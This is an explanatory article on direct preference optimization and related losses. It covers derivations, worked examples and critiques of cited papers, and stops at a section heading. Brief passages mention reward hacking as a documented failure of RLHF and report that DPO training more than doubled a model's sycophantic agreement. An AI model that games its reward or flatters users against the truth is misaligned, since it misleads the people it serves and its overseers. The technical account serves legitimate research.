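# Contrastive preference losses for language models: direct preference optimization and its extensions to groups of responses

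## Background: training a language model on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The loss is contrastive because the training signal comes from the difference between the two responses. Later losses compare groups of good and bad responses to the same prompt, often using the log-sum-exp function.

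Preference training comes late in a language model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, which for Llama 3 was more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Post-training covers everything after that and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Unlike these examples, comparisons between answers also provide information about bad answers, and Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

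The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written $\pi_\theta$. It is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model, usually the policy's starting point, used to measure how far the policy has moved.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a response $y$ with $m$ tokens is the product of the individual probabilities, and taking logs turns the product into a sum:

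$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j}),\qquad \log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j}).$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the product of these probabilities is 0.1. Their natural logs are −0.693, −0.223 and −1.386, which add up to −2.303 (allowing for rounding), the natural log of 0.1.

A token's probability is at most one, so its log is at most zero, and adding tokens to a response can never raise the sum. If every token has probability 0.8, a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −22.3, or about two chances in ten billion. Reasoning models write much longer responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a mean length of 14,628 tokens during reinforcement learning. At 0.8 per token, a response of that length has a log-probability of about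 −3,264. Its probability has more than 1,400 zeros after the decimal point and is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to represent, so software works with the log instead.

Comparing the raw log-probabilities of responses of different lengths can be misleading. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.85, has a log-probability of −32.5, while a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-probability of −22.3. The longer response is about 27,000 times less likely as a whole, even though each of its tokens is more likely. Perplexity, the usual metric for pretraining, avoids this problem by averaging the negative log-probability over the tokens before taking the exponential. DPO instead subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same response from the policy's. If a much longer response has a log-probability of −3,264 under the policy and −3,270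 under the reference model, the difference of 6 means that the policy gives it about 400 times the probability that the reference model does.

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. Training cannot raise one response without taking probability from others.

### Where the comparisons come from

Zeng and colleagues give an example of a preference pair in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests politely acknowledging the delay and offering a reasonable explanation, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The preferred response is usually written $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "loser").

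In the classic procedure, the SFT model produces both responses and a human labeler picks one. Models now do most of the labeling. In the popular datasets that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a strong model rates the outputs of other models. The Swiss team behind the open Apertus 1.5 models used this method (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). They generated responses with a pool of 24 models, had a large judge model rate each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and averaged the four ratings. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, which yielded 245,898 pairs.

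In a later stage of the same project, the 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 12 responses to each prompt and the judge scored all 12. The team again kept only the best and the worst, so the other ten were not used in the loss. Losses for groups of responses are meant to use them too.

Some preference pairs are built without a judge. For much of Olmo 3's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the assumption that the larger model usually does better. The two models average 83.2 and 35.1 on ten benchmarks, so the assumption is safe, though any single pair may be the wrong way round. The team also found that the larger model's responses were useful in a comparison even when imitating them did harm. Further SFT on those responses lowered a 7-billion-parameter Olmo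 checkpoint from 70.3 to 64.5 on the same benchmarks, while DPO with the smaller model's responses as the rejected ones raised the same checkpoint to 72.9.

Preference pairs also carry unintended signals, such as length. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, and larger models tend to write them. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered model-judged pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. A policy trained on such data learns to be wordy, so the Olmo 3 team limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data for its non-reasoning model.

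Responses to mathematics and coding problems can be tested more objectively. An answer checker compares a final answer with a known solution, or runs a program against test cases, and returns 1 or 0. Olmo 3's developers used such checkers for reinforcement learning, but the results can also be used to label preference data. A checker sorts responses into passes and failures, often with several in each group, but does not rank the responses within a group.

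### Bradley–Terry, softmax and log-sum-exp

To learn from comparisons, one needs a link between "this response beat that one" and a number for each response. The link is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

It gives 0.5 at $z=0$, 0.731 at $z=1$ and 0.269 at $z=-1$. It approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes without reaching either.

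The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B has a reward of 1, then A wins with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.389/10.107$, or 0.731. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each reward plus a random error from a standard Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger total.

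This is a strong assumption. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, the reward gaps add, and the model requires A to beat C 88 percent of the time. No set of rewards can fit judges who usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model also cannot exactly fit a checker that always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, because no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1.

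Softmax extends the idea from two responses to many. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

$$\text{softmax}(u)_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives softmax shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With only two scores, softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula.

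Log-sum-exp is the log of that total:

$$\text{LSE}(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{u_k}.$$

The log-sum-exp of the scores 2, 1 and 0 is 2.408, slightly above the highest score. For $n$ scores, it always lies between the maximum and the maximum plus $\log n$. It is close to the maximum when one score is much higher than the rest, as with 2, −5 and −5, which give 2.002. Three scores of 2 give 3.099, so a group can get a higher value just by having more members.

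### Reward models and the KL penalty

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in two stages after SFT. In the first, developers fit a *reward model*: typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They train it to make the observed preferences probable under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

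averaged over the pairs. This is a log-sigmoid loss, and the gap inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 1 costs 0.313, a margin of 0 costs 0.693, and a margin of −1, with the pair in the wrong order, costs 1.313. A little algebra shows that the loss equals the log-sum-exp of the two rewards minus the winner's reward. With rewards of 2 and 1 that is 2.313 − 2, again 0.313. Log-sum-exp is thus already present in the loss for a single pair.

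In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model grades them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more. The objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In words, it is the average, over responses that the policy itself would write, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's:

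$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one half. With $\beta=1$, the trade-off looks like this:

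| Policy's probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.73 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The best policy puts about 73 percent on A. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.1, it puts more than 99.99 percent on A. So, for the same rewards, $\beta$ controls how much of the reference model's spread of answers the best policy keeps.

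Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that drifts far from such text may receive high rewards for bad answers. Second, the penalty preserves variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward responses. The first reason is weaker when a checker supplies the reward. Ettinger and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning relied mostly on checkers, dropped the KL penalty and saw neither over-optimisation nor unstable training.

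RLHF is awkward to run. The policy outputs discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate the expected reward directly, as they would an ordinary loss. They usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which requires several large models and new text from the policy throughout training. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the whole procedure "fiddly" and lists reward hacking and mode collapse among its documented failures. DPO has the same penalised objective but uses an ordinary loss on a fixed set of pairs, without a separate reward model.

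### DPO in current post-training

DPO spread quickly among openly released models. Lambert traces its adoption from Zephyr-β in October 2023 through Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B. In the recipes of 2025 and 2026 it is generally one of several stages. Olmo 3, for example, goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most earlier open reasoning models had skipped preference training, and Ettinger and colleagues argue for restoring it. On ten benchmarks their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. These are single runs, so the gap between 72.7 and 71.9 means little. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a shorter pipeline of SFT, a DPO variant called Anchored Preference Optimization, and a final merging of checkpoints.

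Apertus 1.5 reverses Olmo's order and applies DPO after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues report that preference training raised their development average from 49.3 to 54.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3 to 61.2 percent for the 70-billion one. The results depended heavily on using *online* DPO, in which the policy writes new responses for each batch and a judge picks the pair. The 8-billion SFT checkpoint scored 80.2 on the instruction-following test IFEval. Starting from that checkpoint, DPO on the fixed dataset gave a score of 80.0, and online DPO gave 86.1. The two recipes also used different judges, so the new responses may not explain the whole difference. At 70 billion parameters, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so the team had to run DPO on the fixed dataset first.

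Along with these gains, preference training can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agrees with the user when it should not. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Training on the model-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the big-model-against-small-model pairs alone, so the choice of pairs affected the behaviour even with the same kind of loss. Lambert judges the choice among DPO-like algorithms to be far less important than the starting model and the data.

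## The pairwise loss: derivation and gradient

DPO starts from the penalised objective of RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues find the policy that maximises this objective for a given reward, rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model. This removes the separate reward and leaves a loss on the policy's own probabilities.

### The best policy for a given reward

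Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can be left out of the formulas. Both parts of the objective are averages over responses that the policy writes, so they combine into one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now build a new distribution by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$:

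$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

If this expression replaces $r$ in the objective, the reference model cancels and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the penalty vanishes only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

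The two-response example from the background section confirms this. With rewards of 1 and 0, reference probabilities of one half and $\beta=1$, the products are 1.359 and 0.5, and $Z$ is 1.859. Response A gets 1.359/1.859, or 0.731, and the objective reaches $\log 1.859$, or 0.620. Both values match the best row of the earlier table.

The formula is older than DPO. It is hard to use directly for a language model because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

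### Cancelling the normalising constant

$Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore removes it:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

In the example, the log-ratio is log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 for A and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620 for B. The two log-ratios differ by 1, as the rewards do, although neither equals its response's reward.

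The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Write $u$ for a response's score and $m$ for the margin, and put the prompt back into the notation:

$$u_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),\qquad m=u_\theta(x,y_w)-u_\theta(x,y_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),$$

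with the loss averaged over the pairs. This is the reward model's loss with $u$ in place of $r$. It requires four numbers per pair, namely the log-probability of each response under each of the two models. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, sort training losses by what they match to a target: the policy's distribution, the rewards, the differences between rewards, or the preferences. Each step along that list requires less knowledge of the reward, and DPO is at the far end.

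Rafailov and colleagues call $u$ the *implicit reward*. It is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy gives it a lower one. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO does fit a reward model and that the policy is optimal for that model, which people often miss.

Rafailov and colleagues show that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not limit which preferences or best policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z=1$, provided that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. For rewards of 1 and 0, that member has the values 0.380 and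 −0.620.

### The gradient

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin contains the preferred response's log-probability multiplied by $\beta$ and the rejected one's multiplied by $-\beta$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

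The two responses are swapped inside the sigmoid in the original paper's appendix, but the main text is correct. Gradient descent pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, both with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is $-\sigma(-m)$ for the preferred response and $+\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so every token in a response gets the same coefficient, including those in the correct steps of a rejected solution.

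Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the preferred response 7.4 times its probability under the reference model, and the rejected response one twentieth. The scores are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.378. Other margins give the following values.

| Difference in log-ratios | Margin | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Weight times $\beta$ |
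|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.0982 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.0378 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

When training starts from the reference model, every score is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however easy it is. The weight then falls for pairs in which the preferred response scores higher and rises for pairs in which the rejected response does. A mislabelled pair therefore keeps a large weight if the response labelled as rejected continues to score higher.

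At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 4 means that the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$. If each response has 200 tokens, this is an average change of only 0.1 in each token's log-probability. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fade sooner. At $\beta=0.5$, a difference of 8 in the log-ratios gives a margin of 4. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

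The DPO paper also tested a loss without this weight. That loss raised the preferred response's log-probability and lowered the rejected one's at a constant strength, and training with it could make the model's text degenerate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep lowering the rejected response's indefinitely.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding the same amount to both scores changes neither the margin nor the loss. With $\beta=0.1$, log-ratios of +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one give a margin of 0.5, and so do log-ratios of −8 and −13. The gradient weight is also the same, but in the second case the policy makes the preferred response about 3,000 times less probable than the reference model does.

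This is consistent with the uniqueness result above, in which the level of the scores is fixed because the probabilities sum to one. That sum runs over all responses, but the loss involves only those in the data, so the probabilities of the remaining responses can change to offset any shift. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. Starting from any policy that minimises the loss, one can obtain another minimiser by multiplying the probabilities of all the sampled responses to a prompt by a common factor and distributing the rest of the probability among the unsampled ones in any way.

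Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.2 to response A, 0.2 to response B and 0.6 to all other responses combined. One policy assigns them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and another assigns them 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. Both policies make A three times as likely as B, so they have the same pairwise loss on comparisons between A and B, even though the second produces some other response 96 percent of the time. Which policy training reaches depends on the network and the optimiser. A later section covers how training can lower the probabilities of both A and B.

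### When DPO and two-stage training agree

DPO merges the two stages of RLHF by an exact change of variables, so the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions. Both must use the same comparisons, the same $\beta$ and a reference model that gives every response some probability. The comparisons must also link all the responses that matter; otherwise the loss has many minimisers, as with A and B above. A separate reward model must extrapolate to responses outside the data, and the rewards it assigns them may differ from DPO's implicit rewards.

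Both methods fit the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, so with unrestricted models, preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry assumption cause the same errors in both. The assumption does matter for the claim that the fitted reward is the one that produced the judgments.

$\beta$ sets a stopping point for the margin only if the loss also has a finite optimum. If A beats B in every recorded comparison, there is no such optimum, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. This problem arises for any pair that appears only once, and an unrestricted reward model has it too. In practice, the margin stops growing because training is limited and one network has to fit many pairs at once. IPO, a variant with a fixed target margin, addresses the problem in the loss itself.

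The condition least likely to hold is that the policy can represent the ideal distribution, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted win rates come closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can represent the true reward, DPO can match the true win rates exactly, so the weights do not matter. Otherwise, the weights can determine which reward DPO picks.

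Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where the probabilities are equal. If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, the first wins 73 percent of them, and DPO matches this by raising $\theta$ to $1/\beta$. With $\beta=10$, the probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The second response, which has the highest reward, is now less likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 2 to 1.968. Maximising the penalised reward directly with the same policy would instead lower $\theta$ to about −0.05 and raise the expected reward to 2.017. DPO also lowers $\theta$, to about −0.04, when all three pairs are compared equally often.

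The example proves that the reversal can happen, but it does not show how often it does, because a policy with one parameter is far simpler than a language model. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding adjustable terms to the scores, and report better agreement with held-out preferences than with DPO. A mismatch does not always favour the two-stage method. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case in which DPO stays at the reference model while two-stage training improves on it, and another in which two-stage training ends with a worse policy than DPO.

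Even when two methods share an objective, one may optimise it better. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier's reward. PPO had more information in the latter case, so its lower reward must come from the optimisation. The experiment is evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on a small task, but it gives little evidence about whether the two optima coincide.

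### Does the equivalence depend on the reference model's ranking?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a much stricter condition. In their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the best RLHF policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for $\pi^*$, and again leaving out the prompt, that means

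$$\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}>\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the optimal policy under the KL penalty still favours it too. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5 percent of the pairs in a standard dataset violate the condition that rules this out for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$. They argue that in those cases DPO optimizes relative advantage over the reference model, while RLHF optimizes a different objective.

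A small example contradicts the theorem. The reference model gives the better response, A, a probability of 0.1 and the worse one, B, 0.9. The reward gap is 1 and $\beta=1$. The best RLHF policy gives A a probability of 0.232, so it still favours B and the condition fails. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins 73.1 percent of the comparisons. DPO's average loss over these comparisons is lowest at a margin of 1, which multiplies the reference model's odds of 1 to 9 by $e$. This also gives A a probability of 0.232, so DPO and RLHF produce exactly the same policy.

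The proof errs by counting the pair only in the order in which A wins. Yang and colleagues start from the best RLHF policy, shift a little probability to the preferred response and show that DPO's loss falls. In the example, raising the margin from 1 to 1.2 does lower the loss on A's wins, from 0.313 to 0.263, but the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.586 once B's 26.9 percent of wins are included. The step also doesn't use the violated condition, so it would work equally well where the condition holds and would refute the other half of the same theorem. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution into Bradley–Terry is valid whichever response the best policy favours.

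A low DPO loss does not guarantee that the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's implied choice between two responses compares their ratios to the reference model, not their raw probabilities. If the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is 40 lower than for the rejected one, then at $\beta=0.1$ the policy makes the two equally probable only when the margin reaches 4, and by then the gradient weight has fallen to 0.018. But the best RLHF policy can also favour the rejected response, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This drawback comes from anchoring the policy to a reference model, which both methods do.

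The figure of 45.5 percent also depends on the reward model's scale. The average reward gap divided by $\beta$ was 0.20, so the gap itself was 0.02, which gives a 50.5 percent chance of winning under Bradley–Terry. Preferences that weak would make the labels almost random, so the reward model's scale is probably not the Bradley–Terry scale. A gap of 2 would give an 88 percent chance of winning and remove about a third of the violations, if the reference model's log-ratios are roughly bell-shaped. Those log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69, and some of that spread must come from differences in length rather than quality.

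Yang and colleagues also trained models with a correction that adds a target margin to the loss. To create bad reference models, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20 to 40 percent of the data. With these reference models, DPO had length-controlled win rates of 15 to 17 percent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and the corrected loss had 24 to 28 percent. With the ordinary reference model and a different judge, the rates were closer, at 25.1 percent for DPO and 26.6 percent for the corrected loss. These results support using a larger margin when the reference model is poor. They do not test the equivalence, since none of the runs used two-stage RLHF.

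### How the choice of pairs shapes the result

Kim and colleagues analyse how the choice of which responses to compare affects a single gradient step, in a setting where changing one response does not affect the others. DPO raises a response if its true win rate against its opponents in the data is higher than the win rate that the current policy implies. At the start, every implied win rate is 50 percent, so a mediocre response rises if its opponents are mostly bad and falls if they are mostly good. If Bradley–Terry holds, later steps can correct this, because the implied win rates come to reflect the quality of the opponents.

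Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if the preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. The result assumes that the policy can set each response's probability freely. At the optimum, the average win rate that the policy implies for each response against sampled opponents equals the response's true average win rate against them. When the preferences fit Bradley–Terry, one set of scores matches the true win rate for every pair, so it also matches these averages however the opponents are sampled. Otherwise, no set of scores fits every pair, and the optimum is a compromise that depends on how often each opponent appears.

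For example, suppose that A beats B 55 percent of the time, A beats C 55 percent of the time, and B beats C 95 percent of the time. A wins both of its match-ups. Solving the condition for two sampling distributions gives these results:

| Shares of A, B and C among sampled responses | A's score minus B's | Implied chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | −0.44 | 39% |
| 48%, 48% and 4% | +0.13 | 53% |

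With equal sampling, DPO ranks B above A because B gains so much from beating C. When C is rare, DPO ranks A first. The judges are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels from the same mixture would not change either ranking.

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from Bradley–Terry by taking triangles of responses and adding the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. Under Bradley–Terry, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the sum is always zero. Here it is 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.94, so no scores can fit, even though the judges have a consistent order of preference. The triangle-curl is the average squared sum over random triangles, and it is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. A larger network can fit the best available scores more closely, but it cannot remove the error caused by the departure from Bradley–Terry.

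They also bound how much accuracy is lost when the loss is above its minimum. Accuracy here is the average rate at which judges prefer the response that the policy shifts the odds towards, relative to the reference model. It falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. This accuracy is a limited measure of quality, because both responses can lose probability while the odds between them improve.

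Kim and colleagues recommend training in rounds, with new and better responses each time, so that the data cover more of the good answers. They also use the policy from each round as the reference model for the next. Chen and colleagues show the danger of updating the reference model this way. If two responses start out equally likely, the better one wins 73 percent of the time and $\beta=1$, each round multiplies the odds of the better response by $e$. Its probability rises to 0.731 after one round and 0.993 after five, although the judges still prefer the other response 27 percent of the time. If the reference model is instead set halfway between the original reference and the new policy after each round, measured in log-probability, the probability levels off at 0.881. If the original reference model is kept throughout, the probability stays at 0.731, and the policy can still supply new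 responses for every round.

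## Variants that change the score, the margin or the shape of the loss

Later methods change the score, the margin or the log-sigmoid in DPO's loss, and some change more than one. Most of them fit the template

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,f(u_w-u_l-\gamma),$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, $\gamma$ is a required margin, $w$ is a weight on the pair and $f$ is the shape of the loss. DPO has $\gamma=0$, $w=1$ and $f(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$.

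The abbreviations CPO, MPO and PRO each refer to several methods. For example, MPO means Maximum Preference Optimization in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) and Mixed Preference Optimization in other work. R-DPO, which corrects for length, is unrelated to rDPO, which corrects for wrong labels.

### Scores without a reference model

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy alone:

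$$u(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The reason for the change is that the policy generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked at training pairs whose preferred response had the higher DPO score after training. In almost half of them, the preferred response still had the lower average log-probability.

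The division by length is essential. In the background section's example, a 200-token response had a much lower log-probability than a 100-token one, although each of its tokens was more likely. Its average log-probability per token is −0.163, against −0.223 for the shorter response, so it now scores higher. Without the division, a long preferred response starts with a much lower score than a short rejected one, and training has to inflate the probability of long text to make up the difference. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, a Mistral 7B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 percent, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. DPO's reference model partly corrects for length, because long responses have low log-probabilities under both models.

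Removing the reference model cut running time by about 20 percent and GPU memory by about 10 percent in the same study. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. But the reference model is frozen, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once before training and then unload it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO then needs no more memory than SimPO.

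The larger cost is the loss of an anchor. Suppose that DPO also averaged over tokens, and write $a$ for a response's average log-probability under the policy and $r$ for its average under the reference model. The margin would be

$$\beta(a_w-a_l)-\beta(r_w-r_l).$$

SimPO replaces the second term with a constant $\gamma$. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes $\gamma$ as an implicit reference model, though the two losses are identical only if the reference model's gap is the same for every pair. As the previous section showed, DPO's weight on a pair can become small while the rejected response is still more likely. SimPO's weight stays high until the order reverses, so the policy may move much further from the reference model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small with a low learning rate and varied data. They also warn that, in principle,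 a policy could reach a low SimPO loss while its text degenerates.

ORPO also drops the reference model, but it compares odds. Let $p=e^{a}$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

ORPO's first term is an NLL loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred response, so ORPO can combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Log-odds magnify differences between probabilities close to one. For $p$ of 0.85 and 0.80, the log-odds differ by 0.348, while the logs differ by 0.061. Meng and colleagues got better results by starting ORPO from a fine-tuned model, so their comparison does not test its main convenience, training in a single stage.

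### Required margins

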